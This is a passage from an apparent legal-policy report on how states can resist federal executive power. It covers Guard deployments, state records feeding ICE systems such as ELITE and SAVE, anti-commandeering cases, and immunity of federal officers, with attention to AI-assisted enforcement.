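Oregon and Illinois blocked nearly all of Trump's planned deployments, because trial judges acted within days and appeals courts mostly left their orders in force. California won in the trial court just as fast but lost on appeal, and the troops stayed for half a year. The later states probably benefited from timing, since their judges could see that troops had remained in Los Angeles after it calmed down. The protests in Portland were also much smaller than in Los Angeles.

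Even in Illinois the win was incomplete, because the 300 Illinois Guard soldiers were under federal command for about three months, and Governor Pritzker could not have used them to respond to a flood during that time.

The deferential test mattered less than it first seemed to, because Immergut and the Seventh Circuit both gave Trump a lot of deference and still ruled against him. The Ninth Circuit did the same in California's case on 23 October 2026, when Trump's claim of a rebellion failed even the lenient test from June 2025. Law360's *9th Circ. Blocks Trump's Calif. National Guard Deployment* reported that a divided panel upheld an injunction against the Los Angeles deployment and found a violation of the separation of powers.

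The troops had been gone for ten months by the time the Ninth Circuit ruled. Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, accepted that the ruling would have little immediate effect but valued its narrow definition of rebellion and its conclusion that judges can review such deployments. The Justice Department had tried to drop its appeal, but the court refused to let it, according to Moore (2026) in *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat*. Dropping the appeal would have avoided a precedent that now binds federal trial judges in nine western states. The ruling does not bind judges elsewhere, and it concerned section 12406, not the Insurrection Act.

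### Willing governors and civilian agents

A president doesn't need to federalize the Guard in a state whose governor agrees to deploy it. Governor Bill Lee of Tennessee sent Guard members to Memphis in October 2025 at Trump's request, although the city's mayor had not asked for them. Local officials sued under Tennessee's constitution and laws, which restrict when a governor may call out the Guard. A state judge ruled for them in November, but the troops stayed while the state appealed. Louisiana's governor, Jeff Landry, asked for Guard troops himself, and 350 arrived in New Orleans at the end of December.

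Willing governors also sent troops to Washington, D.C., where the president commands the local Guard and no governor can object. About 2,000 Guard members were there in the autumn of 2025, more than half of them from Republican-led states. Trump extended that deployment through 2026.

The more important substitute is the federal government's civilian force. ICE and Border Patrol agents kept making arrests in Chicago after the courts had blocked the Guard. In January 2026 the administration had about 3,000 federal agents in the Minneapolis area, six times the number of Guard troops it had planned to deploy in Illinois. Minnesota asked a federal judge to end that operation, and she refused. ICE announced the same month that it had more than doubled its force, to 22,000 officers and agents.

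These agents can make arrests, which federalized Guard members normally cannot, and neither section 12406 nor the Posse Comitatus Act applies to them. A president who wanted to seize computers or search an AI company's offices would probably send agents first and use soldiers only if a crowd got in the way. If AI could replace soldiers, as some researchers expect, the rules on calling up the Guard would matter even less.

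Congress could close some of the gaps. Protect Democracy's *Domestic Military Deployment Reforms* supports two proposals. The Sherrill Amendment would require both states' governors to approve before one state's Title 32 troops enter the other. A separate bill would give the mayor of Washington, D.C., control of the D.C. Guard. Neither appears to have become law by early December 2026, and neither would change the Insurrection Act.

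States can do less by themselves. Washington state passed a law in 2025 that bars other states' Guard troops from entering without its governor's permission, but it exempts federalized troops, as the Supremacy Clause requires. A state can also tighten its rules on when its governor may lend troops to the president. The Memphis lawsuit was possible only because Tennessee had such rules, which apply to governors of any party.

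## Can the federal government make state officials and state data serve its AI-based enforcement?

Federal agents can make arrests without a governor's permission, but first they have to find the people they want. State and local governments employ most of the country's police and keep records of where people live, what they drive and which benefits they receive. The Supreme Court has been quite firm that states can refuse to lend their officers to federal enforcement. It has said much less about whether they can withhold their records, which become more useful to the federal executive as it uses AI to choose its targets.

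### The cases behind the anti-commandeering doctrine

The doctrine is fairly new. In 1985 the Supreme Court implied that judges could not enforce the Tenth Amendment on the states' behalf, according to the Constitution Annotated (2022), an official commentary. The Court changed course in 1992.

In *New York v. United States* (1992), six justices struck down a federal provision that required states to arrange for the disposal of low-level radioactive waste by 1996 or take ownership of it. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reasoned that the framers gave Congress power to govern people directly because the earlier system, in which Congress depended on the states to carry out its requests, had failed. She also worried that if Congress made a state open an unpopular waste site, voters might blame state officials who had no say in it. Justice Byron White dissented, arguing that the states had worked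 out the scheme among themselves and asked Congress to enact it, and that New York had already benefited from it.

The Court extended the rule to police officers in *Printz v. United States* (1997). Congress had required local police chiefs and sheriffs to check the backgrounds of handgun buyers until a federal system was ready. Two sheriffs, from Montana and Arizona, sued and won by five votes to four. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that federal power would grow immeasurably if the government could use the states' police at no cost to itself. He also argued that the rule protects the president's power from Congress, because the Constitution makes the president responsible for carrying out federal law and Congress cannot hand that job to thousands of local officers whom the president does not control.

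Justice John Paul Stevens warned in a 1997 dissent that without local help, the federal government would build a bigger bureaucracy of its own. The cost of hiring made that unlikely then, but AI reduces that cost, so his warning is more persuasive now. Justice Stephen Breyer added that the states in Germany and Switzerland carry out many national laws, and that people there think this protects local independence.

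*Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) arose because New Jersey wanted to legalise sports betting, which Congress had forbidden states to do. Justice Samuel Alito saw no real difference between ordering a state to pass a law and ordering it not to. He also wrote that a federal statute can preempt state law only if it regulates private people rather than states. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented mostly over the remedy, and would have kept the parts of the statute that banned private betting schemes.

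### Why information is harder to protect

*Reno v. Condon* (2000) shows a limit of the anticommandeering doctrine. Many states sold drivers' personal details until Congress restricted the practice in 1994. South Carolina sued and lost unanimously. The justices reasoned that Congress was regulating states as owners of databases, that it had put similar limits on private companies that resold the data, and that no state had to pass a law or help enforce one. Congress might therefore be able to require every large database owner, public or private, to give certain records to federal agencies, but a law aimed only at states would be much harder to defend.

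The *Printz* majority also declined to decide whether Congress may require states simply to report information. States already send the federal government a great deal of information under federal programmes.

The main statute in dispute is section 1373 of Title 8, which Congress passed in 1996. Under it, state and local governments may not stop their officials from sending the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) information "regarding the citizenship or immigration status" of any person. It does not require officials to send anything. After *Murphy*, two federal judges concluded that the section was unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Sanctuary" Jurisdictions*. The Center for Immigration Studies, a research group that favours stricter enforcement, points out in *Is Federal Anti-Sanctuary Law Constitutional?* that the federal appeals court in New York accepted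 compliance with the section as a condition of federal police grants. Unlike a direct order, however, a grant condition can be avoided by declining the grant.

In September 2026 the Supreme Court read section 1373 broadly. The administration had connected SAVE, a DHS system that checks people's citizenship, to Social Security records, and a trial judge found that this broke federal privacy laws. The Supreme Court put her ruling on hold in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), reasoning that section 1373 "likely supersedes restrictions on disclosure" in other federal laws. The vote was 6–3, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database* (2026).

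That case was about one federal agency giving records to another, so it involved no order to a state. The administration will almost certainly cite it against states anyway. But the more section 1373 requires of state governments, the more it resembles the law the Court struck down in *Murphy*.

### Lawsuits against "sanctuary" states and cities

A "sanctuary" jurisdiction is a state or local government that limits how much its employees may help with immigration enforcement. Some forbid police to hold a prisoner past the release date at ICE's request, and others restrict the sharing of records. Since February 2025 the Justice Department has sued many of these governments, arguing that federal law preempts their policies. The department has lost nearly every ruling so far. Most of the results below come from ILRC's *Federal Litigation Between the U.S. Government and Sanctuary Jurisdictions*,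 a tracker kept by a legal group that supports immigrants.

| Policy challenged | Case dismissed or policy upheld | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Chicago and Cook County | July 2025 | Federal law permits cooperation but doesn't require it |
| New York's limits on arrests at courthouses | November 2025 | No preemption; the state may decline to assist |
| New York's limits on sharing driver records | December 2025 | No preemption |
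| Colorado and Denver | March 2026 | Congress cannot compel states to run federal programmes |
| Boston | May 2026 | No standing |
| Los Angeles | June 2026 | Ordinance not unconstitutional |
| Newark and three other New Jersey cities | June 2026 | No standing |
| Minnesota, Minneapolis, St. Paul and Hennepin County | July 2026 | Anti-commandeering; no standing on some claims |
| Rochester | September 2026 | Section 1373 regulates governments, not private people |
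| New Jersey's limits on entry to state property | About September 2026 | Anti-commandeering |
| New York City | October 2026 | No standing, no preemption, and anti-commandeering |

The Illinois judge described cooperation under federal immigration law as "permissive, not mandatory" (quoted in Reason, 2025). In the New York City case, the administration argued that it was asking the city only to remove obstacles, not to help. The judge called this a "backdoor around the Tenth Amendment", because it would take away the city's control over its own staff. *Trump Loses Another Sanctuary City Case* (Somin, 2026) quotes the reasoning at length. Somin is a law professor who defends sanctuary policies, and the series of rulings supports his reading of the law.

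New Jersey's case covered state buildings as well as staff. Governor Mikie Sherrill had barred immigration officers from the nonpublic parts of state buildings unless they had a court order or another special reason, and a judge upheld the ban. Somin (2026) writes in *Trump Loses Two More Sanctuary City Cases* that the administration's one recent win depended on the Contracts Clause, which limits a state's power to undo existing contracts.

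Most of these rulings come from trial courts, and the administration has appealed at least seven of them. Older appellate rulings also support the states. The federal appeals court for California upheld that state's sanctuary law in 2019, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The federal appeals court for New Jersey ruled much the same way in 2021. The two rulings based on standing are less reassuring because they depend on state rules. Boston and the New Jersey cities won because those rules would have limited their police anyway, so a court order against the cities would not have helped the government. A city whose state repealed such rules would lose that defence.

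States may not have the same success outside sanctuary cases, which suit the anti-commandeering doctrine unusually well because they concern a government's orders to its own employees. SCOCAblog's *Applying the Youngstown Three Scenario Model to Federalism Conflicts* argues that commandeering is hard to prove and that states' federalism claims against the executive have mostly had limited success.

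### Federal systems that find and rank people

Suppose ICE is looking for a woman who overstayed a visa in 2019. Its file has her name, date of birth and the address she gave on arrival. An AI system can search millions of such files in an afternoon, but it cannot work out where she moved. A hospital bill paid by emergency Medicaid might give her current address, a driving licence would add a photograph, and a camera that reads number plates could show where she parks at night. States and cities hold or collect most of those records.

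Several federal systems use records of this kind, though some mostly do matching and mapping, which people would not usually call AI.

| System | What it does | What it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| ELITE | Maps possible targets, with a file on each person and a score for how reliable the address is | Federal health and immigration records, and commercial data |
| ImmigrationOS | Helps ICE choose whom to deport and follow each case | Federal immigration and other government records |
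| ICE's AI tip processing | Summarises tips from the public and picks out urgent ones | Tips sent to ICE |
| Mobile Fortify | Identifies people from a photograph taken on an agent's phone | Federal photographs, including those taken at borders |
| SAVE | Checks citizenship, many people at a time | DHS, State Department and Social Security records |

The software company Palantir built both ELITE and ImmigrationOS. ICE may also use ELITE for people it is not trying to deport. *ICE shared voter data with Peter Thiel’s Palantir, new documents show* (Knutson, 2026) cites court filings that accuse the agency of storing files in ELITE on people who observe its operations, including their photographs and number plates. Palantir said that it hosts the tool but does not control the data.

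### Medicaid and food assistance

States run Medicaid, but they send detailed records to the federal health department, which pays much of the programme's cost. In June 2025 the department gave DHS data on enrollees from California, Illinois, Washington state and Washington, D.C. A month later it agreed to let ICE search the records of all 79 million people in the programme. The states could not refuse, because they had already handed over the data for another purpose.

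Twenty states sued over how the federal government was using their Medicaid data. They relied partly on the Social Security Act, which restricts the use of Medicaid information to running the programme. In August 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria, in San Francisco, blocked ICE from using those states' data, mainly because the agencies had abandoned a long-standing policy without explaining why. After they published an explanation, he allowed ICE to obtain basic details such as addresses, phone numbers and immigration status from January 2026, because an older immigration statute gives it access to federal records on the identity and location of foreign nationals. He kept medical records off limits, along with data on citizens and permanent residents. Addresses are the useful part for immigration enforcement, so the states lost most of the practical benefit of the August order.

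The states did better with the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps poor households buy food, because they still held the records. In May 2025 the Agriculture Department demanded the names, birth dates, addresses and Social Security numbers of everyone who had applied since January 2020. It relied on its power to audit the programme and on an executive order against "information silos" between agencies. Nearly 30 states complied, by the department's count. More than 20 others sued, and in October 2025 Judge Maxine Chesney stopped the department from cutting their funds. The SNAP statute limits who may see applicants' details, and the department had announced it might share them more widely. In December Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins again threatened to withhold money.

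The two cases suggest that a state should think about a federal data demand before it sends any records. A state that hasn't sent the records can make the government go to court for them. After sending them, the state has to persuade a judge to limit how the government uses files it already holds, and the state may never learn whether the government obeyed.

### Voter rolls

The largest of these disputes concerns lists of registered voters. Since May 2025 the Justice Department has asked nearly every state for its complete list, including driving licence numbers and partial Social Security numbers, which most states leave out of the version they publish. According to the Brennan Center's *Tracker of Justice Department Requests for Voter Information* (2025), the department had sued 30 states and Washington, D.C., by 10 November 2026. Courts had dismissed 28 of the 31 suits, and Oklahoma had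 settled.

The states that held out included Republican-led Georgia, Utah and West Virginia. Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit to Weigh DOJ Voter Roll Demand* (2026) noted that the department also lost before judges Trump had appointed. This sets the voter cases apart from most state lawsuits against the administration, which follow party lines.

Only one of the cases had produced an appeals court ruling by July 2026. The department first sought Michigan's list under three statutes, but on appeal it relied only on the Civil Rights Act of 1960, which Congress passed to help federal officials investigate states that kept Black citizens from voting. The Act covers records that "come into" an election officer's possession. The court ruled in June that this phrase includes papers received from voters, such as application forms, but not a list that officials compile themselves. The judges compared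 the officials to a baker, who comes into possession of flour and eggs but makes the cake (Congressional Research Service, *United States v. Benson* (2026)). One judge dissented, reasoning that the secretary of state did receive the list once her staff had made it. The full court refused to rehear the case in August (Michigan's announcement, *Federal Court Denies Request to Rehear Dismissal of DOJ Lawsuit* (2026)).

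Michigan won on the wording of a statute, not on a constitutional right to keep its list, and Congress could amend that statute. If it did, the anti-commandeering doctrine would probably not help the state much. The Constitution's Elections Clause lets Congress set rules that states must follow when they run congressional elections, so Congress has more power to direct states here than almost anywhere else.

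At least 16 states gave the Justice Department all the voter data it wanted, by the Brennan Center's count. Residents of South Carolina and Nebraska sued their own officials under state law, but the suits only delayed the transfers, according to the State Democracy Research Initiative's *DOJ Lawsuits Seeking States' Sensitive Voter Data*. Private plaintiffs had more success in federal court, where Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled on 9 October 2026 for the advocacy group Common Cause and four of its members. She vacated the department's policy of collecting state voter lists to check them for noncitizens. She also barred it from using the lists it already had, which had come from 18 states according to Roth (2026) in *This week at Democracy Docket*. States may still run their own lists through SAVE.

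Internal ICE reports released that same week suggest that a state's refusal may not keep its voter data from ICE. Knutson found that in a July report, ICE's investigators listed voter data from Missouri, Michigan, New Mexico, Connecticut, Georgia and Kentucky as "pending Palantir entry into ELITE". All of those states except Missouri had refused the Justice Department's demand, and courts had dismissed the department's lawsuits against them. ICE had received 50.6 million voter records from the Justice Department and another 48.4 million through a DHS official, who had obtained them from "independent sources".

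Much of that may have been the public version of the lists, which contains names and addresses but not the numbers the states were protecting. It also isn't clear that ELITE ever held the data. The Brennan Center writes that DHS was using voter records with ELITE's help, but a source told Roth's outlet that nobody had uploaded them. The documents show only that ICE intended to upload them. Even so, the states withheld the most sensitive fields but could not stop ICE from getting other information about their voters.

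### Number plates and driving licences

Federal agencies have been able to search local number plate cameras without suing for access. Thousands of police departments use cameras from Flock Safety, a company that lets departments search one another's data. In 2025 journalists who obtained search logs found that local officers had run thousands of searches for immigration purposes, often as an informal favour to federal agents. Illinois bans the use of its plate data for immigration enforcement, but an audit by the Illinois secretary of state in August 2025 found that Flock had given Customs and Border Protection access to the state's cameras. Flock said it had stopped its trial programmes with federal agencies.

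California has restricted sharing this data with federal and out-of-state agencies since 2016. In October 2025 its attorney general sued the city of El Cajon, whose police were sharing theirs with departments across the country. He could enforce state law against a city, but he had no similar power over a police department in Texas that searched the shared network and passed the results to ICE. A state ban therefore works only if the state also controls who can access the shared network.

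Driving licence records have a similar weakness. States exchange them through Nlets, a computer network they own. Democratic members of Congress told governors in November 2025 that ICE and its investigative branch had made almost 900,000 searches through it in a year, and that few state officials understood how much they were sharing. New York had already cut off immigration agencies. Its law lets them have a driver's record only with a court order or a judge's warrant, which blocks mass searches but still allows them to get a particular suspect's record.

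### The police who volunteer

State and local agencies had about 788,000 sworn officers in 2018, and the federal government had about 137,000 in 2020, according to the Justice Department's most recent full counts before the current expansion. ICE had 22,000 officers and agents in January 2026, fewer than 3 for every 100 state and local officers. If that share of state and local officers joined its enforcement work, ICE's force would double.

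Many local law enforcement agencies have agreed to help ICE under Section 287(g) of the Immigration and Nationality Act, which lets ICE train local officers and give them some of its powers. Some of these officers work only in jails, where they check prisoners' immigration status or serve ICE's warrants. Others belong to task forces that can question and arrest people during ordinary police work. The Obama administration ended the task forces in 2012 after complaints of racial profiling, and Trump brought them back in 2025. ICE had 135 agreements when he returned to office and roughly 1,300 a year later. It now pays the salaries of many of the officers involved.

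The anti-commandeering doctrine does not prevent these agreements, because the agencies consent to them. It also does not stop a state from requiring a reluctant sheriff to seek one. Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires this of sheriffs who run jails, while Illinois forbids its police to sign an agreement. Florida has more agreements than any other state. A president therefore gets the most help in states whose leaders already support the policy and has to send federal agents to the others.

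### The case for giving federal agencies the data

Federal agencies have good reasons to want some of these records. The federal government pays most of the cost of Medicaid and has paid for all SNAP benefits, and only a national comparison can show whether someone is enrolled in more than one state. In July 2025 the federal health department said it had found 2.8 million people who were enrolled in Medicaid in more than one state, or in both Medicaid and a subsidised private plan, in 2024. Rollins later said that the SNAP data had revealed 186,000 dead recipients and about 500,000 people who were paid twice. Some of those people will have moved or died recently, but the federal government should be able to check who is enrolled in the programmes it pays for.

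Voter rolls also contain mistakes. According to Roth, about 400 noncitizens in New Jersey got onto the rolls through a state error and voted. But the federal check makes mistakes too. In *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters*, Joffe-Block (2026) reported that SAVE had wrongly flagged a number of citizens born abroad, whose Social Security records can be out of date. With tens of millions of voters on the rolls, a small error rate could wrongly flag more citizens than there are noncitizens to find.

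Finding fraud rarely requires a permanent file of identities that other agencies can search. Congress has ordered a national system to catch people who claim SNAP benefits in two states. States convert names and Social Security numbers into coded strings before submitting them, and the system reports only the matches. The administration's case for collecting full records would be stronger if it had promised to use them only to find fraud, but in the Medicaid dispute it did the opposite.

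### Does refusal still work?

AI reduces the desk work in enforcement more than the fieldwork. Suppose an arrest takes 10 hours of research and 20 hours of agents' time on the street. Software that did all the research instantly would let the same force make 50 percent more arrests. That gain is large but far smaller than the hundredfold saving in the Pentagon's video analysis programme. A state that withholds its local police therefore still makes the federal executive spend more time on fieldwork, which AI can't yet do.

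Jails are the clearest case. An ICE officer can collect a prisoner from a cooperative jail with little risk or effort. If the jail releases the prisoner instead, ICE needs a team to find the person and arrest them in public. But DHS still learns about the prisoner, because when local police book someone, they send the fingerprints to the FBI, which passes them to DHS automatically. States depend on the FBI's system for their own criminal checks and cannot realistically leave it.

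Refusing to share data is less effective, because federal agencies can buy much of it. ICE has paid companies such as LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters for access to addresses, phone numbers and vehicle records, including billions of license plate sightings from privately operated cameras. The Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that the government generally needs a warrant to get a person's phone location history from the phone company. Agencies have maintained that they don't need a warrant to buy similar data. A bill to stop these purchases passed the House in 2024 but not the Senate.

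Data bought from brokers can only partly replace state records. Brokers usually have stale addresses for people who avoid banks and leases, and they cannot sell a state's licence photographs or its list of Medicaid patients. The administration probably would not have fought so many states over their records if it could buy equally good ones. Its demands for voter records were at least partly about elections, but the agreement to search Medicaid data was plainly about finding people.

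A state's refusal may matter even less for enforcement beyond immigration. A president who wanted to investigate political opponents could start with tax returns, bank reports and social media, none of which belongs to a state. Such opponents also tend to have fixed addresses and public lives.

States can do more than refuse to cooperate. They can collect less data, which leaves less for the federal government to demand. New York City stopped keeping copies of the documents people showed to get its municipal identity card, partly because it feared a future federal demand. States can also review the logs of shared networks and remove departments that misuse the networks. They can regulate data brokers, as long as the law applies regardless of who the customer is. California now lets residents use a single request to tell every registered data broker to delete their information, and brokers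 had to start acting on those requests in August 2026. The law exempts some credit and public records, and it helps only people who know to request deletion.

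## Can a state regulate or prosecute federal officers and contractors?

A state can regulate a company that sells data to ICE far more easily than it can regulate ICE. Federal agents have two separate protections against state law. Intergovernmental immunity limits which laws a state may apply to the federal government and its contractors. Supremacy Clause immunity is a defence for an individual officer whom a state has charged under a valid law, such as the law against murder. The officer must show that the acts were authorised and necessary and proper to the officer's duty.

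California cannot pass a law that tells federal agents when they may draw their guns. But if a federal agent in Los Angeles shoots and kills someone, the state can charge the agent with murder under the law that applies to everyone, and a judge must then decide whether the agent is immune.

### Which laws a state may apply

Intergovernmental immunity goes back to *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819). Maryland had taxed the Baltimore branch of the Bank of the United States, which Congress had created. Chief Justice John Marshall ruled that a state may not tax or otherwise control the federal government's operations, because a state could otherwise tax the bank out of existence.

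A century later, Maryland convicted a postal worker of driving a mail truck without a state licence. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), because a state may not add its own qualifications to those the federal government considers sufficient. But Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes suggested that the driver might still have to obey general traffic rules, such as those for turning at street corners.

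Courts once protected contractors in much the same way, on the theory that the government ends up paying their taxes. The Supreme Court began to abandon that theory in the 1930s. A state may now tax and regulate federal contractors even if this costs the government money, as long as it treats them like everyone else.

Washington state broke that condition at Hanford, where the federal government once made plutonium for nuclear weapons. In 2018 the state made it easier for federal contractors' cleanup workers at the site to get compensation for illness, by presuming that their work had caused many diseases, including most cancers. It gave no such help to workers elsewhere in the state. In *United States v. Washington* (2022) the Supreme Court unanimously struck the law down because it singled out federal contractors for extra costs. Congress had let states apply their compensation laws to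 federal sites, but it had not clearly allowed them to discriminate.

These cases produce two tests, and a law has to pass both.

- **Direct regulation:** Does the law tell a federal agency or officer how to carry out a function of government? If so, it is invalid unless Congress has clearly consented, even if the burden is tiny and the state's own officers must obey the same rule.
- **Discrimination:** Does the law treat the federal government or its contractors worse than others in a similar position, without a real difference between them to justify it?

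Politicians who defend such laws often address only the discrimination test. A passage in *Follow Up Testimony* (Thompson, 2026), submitted to Vermont's legislature, calls this a "category mistake" because a law can treat everyone equally and still regulate the federal government directly. California lost in court for this reason.

### California's mask and identification laws

California passed two laws in September 2025, after masked federal agents carried out immigration raids in Los Angeles. SB 627 banned most face coverings for officers on duty. According to UNC School of Government's *Federal Court Enjoins California’s Law* (2026), it applied to local police, federal agents and officers from other states, but not to California's state officers, such as the Highway Patrol. SB 805 required officers out of uniform to show their agency and a name or badge number during planned arrests and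 crowd control, with exceptions for undercover work, tactical teams and emergencies. An officer who knowingly broke the identification rule could be charged with a misdemeanour.

The Justice Department sued that November. It argued that California was regulating and discriminating against the federal government, and that the laws would endanger agents who already faced harassment and violence.

In February 2026 Judge Christina Snyder blocked California's mask ban but not its identification rule. She didn't think the ban regulated federal agents directly, because it covered law enforcement generally, and she found that agents could do their jobs without masks. According to the passages of her ruling that Reason published, her only objection was that California had exempted its own state officers. California could have fixed that by extending the ban to the Highway Patrol.

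The Ninth Circuit's reasoning left California no such remedy. In April three judges, one of them an Obama appointee, unanimously blocked the identification rule during the appeal. Bennett (2026) wrote for the panel in *United States of America v. State of California* that Snyder had "asked the wrong question" when she considered how much the rule would interfere with federal work. The amount of interference matters when a state regulates a contractor, but a state may not regulate the federal government's own functions at all. California had argued that the rule applied equally to all officers, Fortune reported. Bennett replied that a traffic law regulates driving, which anyone can do, while a rule about how officers identify themselves during arrests regulates something only governments do.

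In October the Ninth Circuit again ruled unanimously that the identification rule was probably unconstitutional. On 17 November Snyder permanently barred California from enforcing either requirement against federal agents, according to Velie (2026), in *Judge bars California from unmasking ICE agents*.

The Ninth Circuit's reading follows the older cases closely, so a state that tries again with a better-drafted mask ban will probably lose too. The rulings also make other remedies harder to use. McMorris (2026) points out in *Appeals Court Blocks ICE ID Requirement* that a person detained by a masked agent may never learn a name or badge number to give a lawyer. State prosecutors have the same difficulty because they must identify an agent before they can bring charges.

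### How Supremacy Clause immunity works

The leading case is *In re Neagle* (1890). David Neagle, a deputy federal marshal, was guarding Supreme Court Justice Stephen Field on a train through California. David Terry, a former chief justice of the state who had threatened Field, attacked Field in a station restaurant, and Neagle shot Terry dead. California arrested Neagle for murder. The Supreme Court ordered his release because federal law authorised him to protect Field, and he had done no more than was necessary and proper to do so.

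Courts still ask those two questions. On the second, they generally require that the officer honestly believed the act was necessary and had reasonable grounds for the belief. This test can protect an officer who makes a fatal mistake. During a 1972 federal drug raid on a cabin in northern California, agent Lloyd Clifton saw a colleague stumble, thought the colleague had been shot, and killed an unarmed man who was running away. In *Clifton v. Cox* (1977), the Ninth Circuit stopped California from prosecuting Clifton, despite allegations that he had exceeded his authority.

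A charged officer will usually ask to move the case from state to federal court, a step called removal. The charge must relate to the officer's duties, and the officer must raise a plausible federal defence. In *Mesa v. California* (1989) the Supreme Court refused removal to two postal drivers charged over traffic accidents, because they had raised no federal defence. Removal changes the judge and the pool of jurors, but state prosecutors still run the case under state criminal law. A president cannot pardon state crimes, so an officer who expects a pardon for breaking federal law could still face state prosecution.

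*Idaho v. Horiuchi* may have gone further than any other modern state prosecution of a federal agent for a killing on duty. During the 1992 siege of a family's cabin at Ruby Ridge, Idaho, the FBI sniper Lon Horiuchi fired at an armed man running for the door and killed Vicki Weaver, who was standing behind it holding her baby. A county prosecutor charged him with involuntary manslaughter in 1997, and a federal judge dismissed the case the next year. In June 2001 the Ninth Circuit revived it by six votes to five, because the two sides disputed facts that determined whether Horiuchi had acted reasonably. A new county prosecutor then dropped the charge, and the court withdrew its ruling because there was no longer a case to decide. The case showed that such a prosecution could survive an early challenge, but it left no binding precedent.

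AI could make the immunity easier to claim. Suppose agents break down the wrong door because a federal system rated the address as highly reliable, and one of them shoots a frightened resident. The agent can cite the rating as a reasonable ground for being there. A prosecutor would have to show that the agent knew the ratings were often wrong, or that the shooting was unreasonable no matter who lived there. The official who approved the system would be even harder to prosecute, because approving software is only indirectly connected to the shooting.

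### Why federal officers need some immunity

States have repeatedly used their criminal law against federal officers who were doing lawful and sometimes admirable work. In 1962 federal marshals protected James Meredith as he became the first Black student known to enrol at the University of Mississippi. A mob attacked them, and two people died in the riot. A local grand jury then indicted the chief marshal, James McShane, over the use of tear gas, but a federal court freed him. Without immunity, McShane would have had to persuade a Mississippi jury of that period that he was right to use force against white rioters.

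In 2004 Wyoming prosecutors brought trespassing and littering charges against two men who had been fitting wolves with radio collars for the federal wildlife service. An appeals court found the men immune and thought the prosecution was really an attempt to hinder an unpopular federal programme.

The same could happen with AI. If Congress ordered inspections of frontier developers, a prosecutor who wanted to protect a local company might charge the inspectors with trespassing. People who want strong federal AI safety rules therefore also have a reason to want this immunity.

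### The Minneapolis killings

An ICE officer shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis in January 2026, and federal officers killed Alex Pretti there later that month. Local investigators asked to work with the federal government on Good's case, as they had on earlier ones, according to ProPublica's *Minnesota Kicks Off Legal Battle With Trump Administration* (2026). They did not get the access they wanted, and Minnesota sued for the evidence in March.

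MPR News' *Trump administration stopped sharing evidence in Good and Pretti killings* (2026) reports that federal officials began handing over body camera video and recorded statements in July. Hennepin County Attorney Mary Moriarty expected to receive everything, but the transfers soon stopped. On 10 September the federal prosecutor's office in Minnesota told her that they were on hold indefinitely "in light of challenges with D.C." By October the state still lacked Good's clothing, the phones of the officers involved and recordings of important interviews.

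The missing material matters because immunity depends heavily on what an officer perceived and believed. Bystander video shows that the officer who killed Good fired once from in front of her car as it started to move, then twice more from beside the driver's window. Prosecutors would probably concentrate on the later shots, since the car was no longer coming towards him. They would also want to know what he later said about those seconds.

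The administration has suggested that Minnesota has no jurisdiction to investigate federal officers. That is hard to reconcile with *Neagle*, in which the Court asked whether the marshal's conduct was necessary and proper rather than declaring federal officers exempt from state law. The Justice Department also argues that it may decline to share information, and that its rules on requests for evidence apply only once formal legal proceedings have begun, which they had not when Minnesota asked. But prosecutors want the evidence in order to decide whether to start proceedings.

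Prosecutors had announced no charges over either death by late October. *Decision on Charging Renee Good and Alex Pretti's Killers Looms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that the charging decision had become an issue in the election for Moriarty's successor, who takes office in January 2027. As in Idaho, a change of prosecutor could decide the outcome.

The county has charged an ICE agent in a less serious case, for allegedly pointing a gun at another driver on a highway. In June he asked to move the case to federal court, and prosecutors objected, according to FOX 9's *Hennepin Co. prosecutors fight removal of ICE criminal case to federal court* (2026). An agent who threatens a motorist out of irritation has a much weaker claim to immunity than one who shoots during an arrest, so this case could test how far the defence extends.

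### Suing federal officers under state law

People injured by federal officers can also sue for money. Smith (2026), in *Collateral Accountability*, calls such suits the oldest check on federal lawlessness. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court made a navy captain pay for seizing a Danish ship, even though he was following President John Adams's instructions, because Congress had not authorised that kind of seizure.

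Lawsuits against federal officials have become a weaker check. A federal statute lets people sue state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights, but no statute does the same for federal officials. In *Bivens* (1971) the Supreme Court allowed such a suit without a statute, but has since refused to extend that ruling to almost any new situation. In 1988 Congress replaced most ordinary injury claims against federal employees with claims against the federal government.

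Some states are trying to fill the gap with laws that let people sue federal officers for constitutional violations. These laws rely on an exception in the 1988 statute for suits over "a violation of the Constitution of the United States". Supporters read the exception as covering any suit over a constitutional violation, even one that a state statute authorizes. Opponents say Congress meant to preserve only *Bivens* suits. The Supreme Court has not settled the question.

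*This Maine Lawsuit is Testing the Boundaries of Suing Federal Immigration Agents* (De La Hoz, 2026) describes a man's state-law suit against the ICE agents he says wrongfully arrested him. The case was still pending in September. In December 2025, Illinois passed a law aimed at people who violate constitutional rights during civil immigration enforcement. The Justice Department sued to block it, and in August 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss that challenge, Legal Newsline reported (Bilyk, 2026). In April, California legislators were considering a similar measure and a proposal to bar immigration agents from jobs with California police forces, according to KQED.

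Illinois has probably taken the bigger legal risk. Civil immigration enforcement is almost entirely federal work, so a judge could easily see the law as discrimination against the federal government. A law that lets people sue any officer, local or federal, for the same violation would be safer. It would still differ from an ordinary traffic rule, though, because it would expose federal agents to damages for how they make arrests. Supporters can answer that the Constitution already binds those agents, so the law adds no new rule of conduct.

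Victims can still seek compensation from the government. In 2017 FBI agents raided the wrong house in Atlanta after one of them relied on a GPS device. In the resulting case, *Martin v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that the government cannot use the Supremacy Clause as a defence, because Congress made state injury law the standard for such suits. A family raided because of an AI system's error could bring the same kind of claim, although the government has other defences. Good's family sued the government and the officer on 1 October 2026.

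### How much protection contractors share

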